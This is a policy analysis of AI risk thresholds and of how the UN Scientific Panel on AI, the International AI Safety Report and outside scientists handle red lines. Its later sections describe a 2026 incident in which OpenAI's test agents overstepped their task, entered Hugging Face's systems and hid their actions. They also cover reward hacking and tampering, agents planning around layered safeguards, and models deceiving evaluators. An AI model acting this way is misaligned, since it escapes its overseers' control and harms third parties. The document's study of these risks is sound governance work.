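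If this is right, test scores are the wrong basis for thresholds. A model that is harmless when it drafts letters could be dangerous in the control room of a power grid, even though its score is the same. The 2026 report partly accepts this, explaining that the risk of losing control of a system depends on how critical its environment is, what it can access and what it has permission to do.

Dobbe's argument works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Somebody who wants to build a weapon will use the model in whatever setting suits the purpose, so its capabilities matter almost regardless of the setting its developer intended. Capability thresholds therefore make more sense for biological weapons than for, say, errors in medical advice, where a hospital's procedures may matter as much as the model.

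A separate complaint concerns the choice of risks. Dobbe notes that the 2025 report neither considers whether its list is complete nor explains how the authors decided what to include. He wanted more attention to ecological damage, inequality and threats to democracy. The choice of risks affects thresholds because governments are unlikely to set a limit for a danger their scientific advisers left out.

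The authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Dobbe, but the 2026 report lists him among its informal reviewers. One of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had earlier written a paper with him on analysing hazards in AI systems. The report also includes system safety analysis among its methods for assessing risk.

Bengio and colleagues now explain their choice of risks. They focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, and they leave broader social effects to others, including the UN Panel. This answers the complaint that they gave no explanation, but the new scope is further from what Dobbe wanted because it drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation", but does not say who took part or what they advised.

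The International AI Safety Report observes that companies' existing frameworks concentrate on a few dangers, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and give less emphasis to others such as unlawful surveillance. The same criticism could be made of the report, which also leaves out some risks. Dividing the work with the UN Panel is a reasonable answer for a report with limited time and staff, provided that the panel studies the omitted risks in comparable depth.

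### From the report to a rule

It is unclear whether any government has yet cited the report to justify a threshold. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, before the report's first full edition, so its threshold for training computation cannot have come from that edition.

The interim report had the best opportunity to influence a threshold because it appeared in the same month as the Seoul summit, where developers and governments made promises about risk thresholds. But the UK's announcement presented it as showing what AI could do if governments "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". The UK thus used a neutral review to argue for cooperation, but didn't use it to support any particular limit.

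Governments can cite the 2026 report as evidence that companies' thresholds are inconsistent and that nobody independently validates them, but it does not propose a numerical threshold. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) describes the report to the public as scientific information to support policymaking and notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations.

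## The UN Panel on AI: its mandate and its first report

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, but the General Assembly appointed its 40 experts. The Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a vote, wrote the Panel's mandate and can decide whether it continues.

The idea for the panel came from a High-Level Advisory Body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on governing AI, a situation Guterres wanted to change. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, but left the details for later.

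### How "non-prescriptive" entered the mandate

Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on those details from January 2025. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed that the Panel look ahead at where AI was going, issue "early warnings" and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The first full draft, in March, did not forbid the Panel to prescribe policy.

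Others wanted tighter limits. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the Panel would only distil existing knowledge, not conduct new research. The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries that negotiated jointly with China, wanted government representatives to form a plenary above the scientists, much as they do at the IPCC. It expected policy recommendations to come from the other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

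The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in the second revision of the draft resolution, on 4 June 2025, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary of the changes by the civil-society project CADE. The Costa Rican and Spanish diplomats told delegations that they had worked from governments' edits and added "bridging proposals" where governments disagreed. The draft does not show who asked for the word. The same revision removed a proposed government plenary on AI to which the Panel would have reported twice a year. This looks like a trade in which the scientists avoided a supervising body but gave up the freedom to make recommendations, though the drafts do not prove it.

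Two weeks later, Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that follows internet policy, reported that the Group of 77 and China still could not support the text. A fourth revision went out on 17 July under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless somebody objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, asks for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", with shorter thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit. It does not define "non-prescriptive". The Panel follows the IPCC's norm, but no government approves its text. The co-chairs only have to brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. Delegates can therefore object to a sentence they find prescriptive but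 cannot delete it, which leaves the Panel to enforce the rule on itself.

The mandate also covers only the synthesis and analysis of existing research. The Panel could therefore report on a threshold that others had proposed and studied, but it would have little basis for developing a new one.

The Panel's scientists may not prescribe, and the resolution does not explicitly empower the Dialogue to make recommendations either, although the Group of 77 expected it to. The Dialogue is a platform for discussion that meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary.

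### No military AI

The resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", a restriction that became stricter during the negotiations. The second revision of the draft only recalled that the Global Digital Compact concerned non-military matters. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that the third explicitly excluded military uses. The fourth extended the exclusion to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

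This prevents the Panel from addressing some of the most obvious candidates for a red line, including an AI system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Panel's first report gives this as the reason it does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. The report also leaves out military misuse of chemical and biological weapons, though it still covers misuse by terrorists and other private groups. That division is awkward because the same model could help both an army and a terrorist group, and a test of its abilities would give the same score in either case.

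### Forty members and two votes against

Guterres chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The two Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. The two American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

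Appointments of this kind often pass without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and 72 members not voting. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

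The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also quotes her as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." It reports a complaint that the selection was not transparent.

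The Panel has no power to regulate, so the main objection does not fit its mandate very well. The United States also did not force a vote on that mandate in August, when the General Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus. That same morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, American diplomats demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The ban on prescribing may have helped keep the United States from objecting in August, but it did not win American support in February.

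Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish those procedures. This was sensible advice because the panel has only its own judgment to keep it from being prescriptive.

### What the report says about thresholds

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months and published it on 1 July. The panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its members declare broad agreement with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point.

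The Panel's discussion of thresholds is brief and critical. It notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". The companies also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. The Panel concludes that without independent assessment similar to that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

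The report's longest example is cybersecurity. In April 2026, the few organisations with access to Mythos and similar restricted models began using them to find flaws in widely used software before attackers did. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best new models scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

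The Panel cites this case to show how much power developers have over safety decisions. It does not judge whether the developers were right to restrict the models, or whether governments should have required the restrictions. A minister reading the report learns that companies considered the new models too dangerous for general release, but not whether a score of 66.6% had already been too high.

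Lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle for biological weapons. The Panel finds that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop dangerous organisms, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the size of the risk. It proposes no threshold for this or any other danger from the most advanced models. It also does not compare companies' thresholds one by one, as the International AI Safety Report does, so a government that wanted to write its own would find less to use in the Panel's report.

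### Informing or recommending?

Two sentences near the end of the report are harder to call neutral. In the first, the Panel writes that "a balanced approach" to governing AI would combine binding law with softer measures such as ethical codes, voluntary commitments and technical standards.

The Panel's support for a "balanced" mixture of governance instruments is a weak recommendation. The word "balanced" expresses approval and implies that a government relying only on voluntary commitments has got the balance wrong. But the Panel does not name any law that governments should pass, and many governments could claim to have such a mixture already. The Panel also counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and admits that there is little evidence of how well they work. If so, it cannot know that a mixture works better than a few well-chosen rules, although using a mixture may be prudent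 when it is unclear which instruments work.

The second sentence calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The phrase implies a range of options, but the platform is the only new one the Panel presents. The Panel lists existing venues, such as the AI summits, standards bodies and the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and finds them all "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It describes the platform as complementary to these venues. Still, UN officials run the Panel's secretariat, and a UN body that recommends a larger role for the UN ought to show why the alternatives are worse.

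Other passages have attracted less attention but go further:

- On children, the Panel argues that banning all access to generative AI for minors would block useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults. This is an argument against a particular red line.
- On persuasion, it calls for regulation of the systems that target and amplify content, and not only of the content.
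- On AI agents, which act with little supervision, it writes that systems must have explicit criteria for when an agent has to defer to a human. It does not suggest the criteria.
- On language, it concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless somebody has properly adapted and tested them for the local language and culture.

The last of these comes closest to setting a threshold, because it states a condition that a system should meet before anyone relies on it. The evidence for this condition includes a machine translation error in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Few governments would defend such a mistake, which also makes the condition easier to support.

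The Panel gives quite a lot of advice, but it avoids naming a risk or capability threshold for frontier models. This may be the most important part of the restraint that governments asked for, though the term "non-prescriptive" suggests a broader restraint.

The people presenting the report were less restrained. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high", without saying what level would be acceptable. UN News' *'The science is here'* reported that Guterres told governments "do not wait". As Secretary-General he is free to urge action, but journalists and ministers are unlikely to distinguish his message from the Panel's findings.

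### A neutral definition of AI

The writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio thinks the Panel became political by trying to be neutral. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases and referred to objectives that may be explicit or implicit. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed". The Panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither design nor objectives.

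Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere", which seems to act independently of the people who built it. He objects, for example, to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In his account, companies strengthened this habit by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and executives then released the models because their business depends on keeping users engaged. He points to the IPCC as a better example because it attributes global warming to human activity without departing from science.

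The criticism matters for thresholds because a panel's description of a danger affects what governments try to limit. If sycophancy develops in models, the obvious response is to test for it and set a maximum score. If it results from a company's choice of training method, a government can also regulate that choice, for instance by restricting training that rewards engagement. Dobbe's complaint that the International AI Safety Report treats safety as a property of models leads to a similar conclusion.

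Salvaggio overstates how far the Panel hides the people responsible. The Panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", reports that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, and calls for legal incentives for firms to build safer systems. Salvaggio acknowledges one such passage, on design and deployment decisions, but treats it as an exception. He is also too quick to describe deceptive behaviour as engineered. Developers do not always intend or foresee what their models do, which is one reason to test them. A company can be responsible for behaviour it did not intend, as a car maker is for faulty brakes, and the Panel could state both the responsibility and the lack of intent.

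### A reading from Shanghai

Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, published on the first day of the Geneva dialogue, was much warmer. It praised the report for avoiding a choice between restricting AI and encouraging innovation, and for treating developing countries as participants in governance, not just as recipients of technology. It also welcomed the report's recognition of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

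The Fudan commentary accepts that the Panel records agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy, but later says the report suggests that more independent testing, continuous monitoring and incident reporting will be needed. Even sympathetic readers evidently take some of the findings as advice. The commentary asks for later reports to cover more on public computing power, chip export controls, liability for AI agents and ways to verify compliance across borders. It also lists safety, but not a limit on model capabilities.

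China's government has similar priorities. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the Chinese representative asked it to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use or assess AI. For many UN members, unequal access to AI is at least as urgent as deciding when to stop a frontier model.

### The dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the report came out. The UN expected more than 30 of the Panel's members to attend. Egriselda López of El Salvador, a co-chair of the meeting, described it to UN News (2026) as the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. Ressa asked whether the member states would act.

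On the second day, Panel member Sonia Livingstone presented findings on human rights. In 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom had reported that somebody used AI to make sexually explicit fake images of them. The report puts the total at about 1.2 million children. According to *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026), the main question that day was who is legally responsible when AI causes harm.

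Unlike a threshold, liability makes somebody pay after the damage, though it may also encourage more care beforehand. It suits harms with identifiable victims, such as those caused by these images, but works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay. The delegates had good reason to discuss harms already happening, but doing so did not require anyone to decide how much future risk is acceptable.

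### Could the Panel survive naming a line?

Supporters of restraint can argue that a body answering to every government would not last long if it told some of them where to stop. The Panel does depend on governments. The resolution provides for a secretariat within existing UN resources and invites voluntary contributions, which for the first report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and one private foundation. The Assembly may decide on the Panel's future at the session opening in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

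A limit on frontier models would mainly affect the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The United States already opposes the Panel. China and the Group of 77, which includes most UN members, support it, but they could turn against it if it recommended, for example, that no developer publish the weights of a model above some level of cyber ability. The Panel writes that open-weight models let poorer countries adapt AI to local needs and keep sensitive data within their borders, but also that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once the weights are public. To recommend a threshold for open weights, the Panel would have to put one of these concerns ahead of the other.

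The argument that a recommendation would destroy the Panel is untested and has weaknesses. The Panel needs only a majority in the Assembly, which approved its appointment by 117 votes to 2 despite American opposition. Most countries have no frontier developer to protect, and some might welcome a limit on models they can neither build nor inspect, particularly as the Panel finds that poorer countries are more exposed to misuse.

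The Panel's mandate forbids it from recommending a risk threshold on its own initiative. If it did so, hostile governments could object that it had exceeded its mandate, and even friendly governments would find that hard to dismiss. But the mandate does not stop the Panel from describing which abilities would be a warning sign, or from setting out what different limits would require and cost. Governments could also ask it for more, as European governments once asked scientists for critical loads. The Panel writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

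Their next good opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when the Panel is due to present its first comprehensive report. Before or around then, the meeting's co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. An earlier draft of the mandate provided for talks on a separate resolution on AI governance, but the fourth revision dropped them, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Governments are therefore more likely to produce a list of priorities than a threshold.

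The Panel also plans thematic briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. In September 2026 it issued a brief on a more urgent matter, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

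## The UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their task and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) assessed the incident in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Although the incident was alarming, the Panel's mandate did not allow it to prescribe a policy response.

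### What the Panel found

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. Bengio says that all three came together in summer 2026 in a real system, not in a laboratory.

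The Panel's definition of loss of control is looser than the International AI Safety Report's, which covers only cases where people cannot readily regain control. People did halt OpenAI's agents, so the incident falls outside the Report's definition. Whether it meets the Panel's depends on how much weight one puts on the word "reliably". The Panel avoids the question by writing only that the risk factors for loss of control came together.

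The immediate lesson in the press release is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The graver lesson is that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief says this can happen through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. More capable agents are better at finding loopholes and hiding their actions. The Panel therefore concludes that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

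### Observed facts and possible futures

The brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. For the facts, it relies on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It also examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious problems in more capable agents, but does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. The brief finds that no reliable estimate exists.

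It would be hard for the Panel to estimate a probability from one incident, because it would need to know how many similar tests had passed without trouble. The press release also makes clear that the uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This warning is useful because a minister could easily mistake a missing estimate for a low one.

The factual half of the brief also has weaknesses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigations of the incident as voluntary and limited, and finds that they left important questions unanswered. The Panel has no power to demand documents, so most of its facts are ones the companies chose to disclose or METR could establish within a limited scope.

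The press release also blurs a distinction that the brief draws. It first says it is an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The next sentence says, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." This presents an open question about the future as a conclusion about the present, and most of the headlines were based on that conclusion.

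### Options without a threshold

According to the Panel's web page, the brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers, "rather than issuing recommendations". The press release adds medicine. The options include:

- incident reporting, so that others can learn from a failure
- independent scrutiny of companies and their systems
- layered safeguards, or defence in depth, so that one failure does not cause an accident
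- civil liability for harm
- insurance, which can reward companies for being careful

None of these is a capability or risk threshold. Aviation has numerical risk limits, but the press release mentions only procedures such as incident reporting. That is understandable, since regulators can check aviation's limits against decades of flights and AI agents have no comparable record.

A government that adopted these options would still have to set its own thresholds, including which incidents must be reported. The Hugging Face incident was the subject of the UN Panel's first brief, yet GovAI notes that, according to Californian officials, it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting in California, OpenAI's home state. A panel could set out what a reporting rule would have to cover to include such an incident, and how many minor incidents it would also include, without recommending the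 rule.

How many layers of safeguards are enough depends on how much risk the government accepts. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer misses one dangerous action in ten. If the layers fail independently, three of them together miss 1 in 1,000 and four miss 1 in 10,000. But if an agent understands the whole arrangement, it might get past each later layer half the time once it has passed the first. Three layers would then miss 1 in 40 (1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2), 25 times as many as if they failed independently. The Panel worries about agents that plan around safeguards in this way, and because of them a government cannot simply copy the number of layers used in another industry.

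The brief does not give goals or trade-offs for its options, and neither does the International AI Safety Report for its list of ways to build resilience. Even a rough judgment of which options would have prevented this incident, and how much each would hinder testing, would help a minister choose between them. On the scale of prescription, the brief reports evidence and names warning signs but only begins to map options.

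### How options became a call to act

The Panel's message became stronger as it was passed on, starting with the press release, which quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Lu was speaking as one expert, and the sentence does not specify which safeguards or who should pay for them. Still, the statement is a call for action in an official document whose last paragraphs describe the Panel's reports as non-prescriptive.

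UN News then attributed the call to the whole Panel. Its story, reprinted as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), opens by reporting that the Panel "called on Monday for AI safeguards to be adapted". The attribution came from the UN's own news service on the day of publication, so careless reporting by outsiders can hardly explain it.

Other outlets mostly repeated the conclusion about safeguards. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) stayed close to the press release and reported a warning but no demand. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026) was similar. The News International's headline, *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), widened the claim from a traditional model of safeguarding to AI safety as a whole.

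Two Chinese outlets went further. The technology news site IT之家 headlined its report *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026), meaning that countries should control AI agents early and need not wait until the risks are fully clear. According to DoNews' *联合国专家小组呼吁立即管控高风险AI智能体* (2026), the Panel called on governments to control high-risk agents immediately. DoNews labels this item as AI-generated in a notice below it.

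The brief does give some basis for the reports of urgency. IT之家 quotes a passage that describes loss of control as exactly the kind of problem the precautionary principle addresses, because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible but its probability is scientifically uncertain. The principle dates from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. IT之家 also reports the Panel's view that stronger protections need not wait until researchers fully understand how such incidents happen. Neither the press release nor the web page mentions precaution.

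The Panel's statement that the world need not wait is advice about when to act, although it leaves open what to do and how much risk to accept. One can defend the passage as conditional, because governments adopted the principle and the Panel only points out that loss of control meets its conditions. But anyone who accepts both the principle and the Panel's point must conclude that governments should not wait. The Panel comes very close to stating that conclusion itself when it says the world need not wait. IT之家's headline therefore exaggerates less than it might seem to.

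The Panel may well be right about waiting. But the evidence dilemma is that acting too early and waiting too long can both be mistakes, and deciding which would be worse is a value judgment. The Panel would have been more candid if it had disclosed that judgment on its web page, where it promises not to make recommendations.

### Misalignment or corporate misbehaviour?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object less to the Panel's advice than to its diagnosis. They ask why the Panel picked this case for its first brief and treated it as a problem of AI agents. To them it looks like a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give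 agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce few rules.

The diagnosis affects how governments respond. They will probably fund alignment research and better technical controls if they blame the model's goals, but will ask who should pay if they blame the company's conduct. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for misconduct is already reason enough to act, and that the Panel did not need to rely on disputed scenarios of catastrophe. They also dislike the brief's language, which attributes something like "motivated reasoning" to the agents. They think this treats plausible text as evidence of a mind.

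Some passages in the brief answer them. A note on language explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief calls civil liability an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, and discusses how it can encourage companies to prevent harm. It then lists the difficulties of applying liability to advanced AI: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm.

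Lawyers disagree about how serious these difficulties are. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a suitable framework in the doctrine of ultrahazardous activity. Under this doctrine, anyone who does something exceptionally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives, pays for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution. Victims would not have to prove that a company was careless, but they would still have to trace the harm to a particular company's agent, and a bankrupt company still could not pay. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also hopes liability can work but thinks the law needs three changes first. The Panel's caution about liability is therefore reasonable and not merely a way to spare companies.

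The brief acknowledges that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, so it favours several layers of risk management. These layers include a company's decisions about what an agent can access and who monitors it. Courts could use them to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. Research on misalignment could also strengthen a lawsuit, since a developer that had read the brief could hardly argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

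The Panel did address companies' responsibility, but the complaint that it gave this too little emphasis has some merit. The press release does not mention liability, and its sentence about overlooked cybersecurity practices does not name who overlooked them. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. That delay was a failure of oversight, whatever goals the agents had. Salvaggio had made much the same complaint about the Panel's first report, and a clause naming OpenAI's part in the incident would have been enough to answer it.

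A brief entitled "corporate misbehaviour" would not have been neutral either. It would have pushed governments towards lawsuits and fines, just as this one pushes them towards technical safeguards, and it would have explained less about why the agents behaved as they did.

### Choosing the subject and the week

A panel can thus steer policy without recommending any, through its choice of topic, framing and timing. IT之家 counts several similar incidents since the breach became public, involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the Panel had others to choose from. It could also have started with child safety or the environment, on which it plans briefs. Either topic would have directed that week's attention to different laws and companies.

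The Panel had good scientific reasons to choose this case. It happened outside a laboratory, two companies had disclosed details, and METR had investigated. But choosing the best-documented incident favours incidents that companies disclose. A brief would never cover a worse failure that a developer kept quiet, and governments might base their thresholds on the kind of failure they had read about. The Panel partly recognises this when it observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

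The Panel released an advance unedited version of the brief so that leaders would have it during the Assembly's High-Level Week, and it offered its members for interviews. American and Chinese officials were holding talks on AI that week, according to IT之家, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the release. The press release suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", a phrase that at the UN refers to states acting together against threats to peace. The brief could affect what leaders discussed even if no government accepted a recommendation.

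The Panel should publish its criteria for choosing a topic, such as an incident's severity, whether it crosses borders and how good the evidence is, along with the topics it considered and turned down. This would be a better remedy than asking the Panel to publish when nobody is paying attention, which would be perverse. The Panel could add the criteria to the published procedures that Britain requested in February.

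## Scientists who name red lines outside the official panels

Many scientists, including some who write for the official panels, recommend limits on AI in their own names. No mandate then prevents them from naming a red line, but governments have not asked for their advice and need not respond to it.

### Five lines from Beijing

In March 2024, 24 experts signed a joint statement at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists from China and the West. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

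- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help, which also rules out building a new system at least as capable
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
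- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines

The other four red lines depend on the one on deception, because a test is worthless if the system can fool the people running it. Several of the lines forbid an ability rather than an act. A model that could copy itself but never has would already cross the line, so the statement is closer to a set of capability thresholds than to a list of prohibited uses.

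IDAIS also wants the lines enforced. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to keep access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, a demand IDAIS repeats in its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the group's London Declaration prioritizes preparing for attacks, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure and improving safeguards on the most advanced models.

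### A call without a list

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it.

The call does not name any red lines. Its website gives examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control. But the campaign endorses none of them in particular and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the call easier to sign. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and neither had to accept a limit on a specific model.

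The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six dangers came up independently at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. However, the workshops were not fully independent, because one campaign convened them all. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), an expert meeting called the Athens Roundtable produced a longer list, which added AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights and justice. Agreeing on where to set each limit is much harder than agreeing on which dangers need one.

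The campaign also suggested that the UN Panel publish a brief on the scientific consensus about which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. The Panel has not yet done so, but it could within its mandate if it assessed proposed lines without endorsing any.

### Thresholds from Berkeley

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to a usable rule. Their report, from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including these:

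| Risk | A model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals |
| Autonomy | can copy itself, or substantially speeds up AI research |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Discrimination | shows more bias than industry standards accept, and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
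| Economic disruption | can displace many jobs without adequate protection, leaving large groups in poverty |

The report says it does not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes. It leaves most of the numbers to governments and companies, as in a sample threshold for misinformation that reaches an extra "x%" of people. Its main contribution is advice on choosing those numbers. For example, when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the threshold might be halfway to a human expert's ability, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

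Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds and prefer to err on the side of safety while data are scarce. They openly take a side in the evidence dilemma, which the official panels mostly avoid doing. They also hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Yet crossing some of their thresholds would lead only to stricter precautions, not to a halt, because they deliberately place thresholds well short of the outcomes they fear. This is sensible, but many of their "intolerable" thresholds therefore work as warning signs.

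### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, recommend a single red line. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much control people keep. At the lowest level, a model's output does not affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses tools and decides when to continue, but it can use only functions that developers have given it. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

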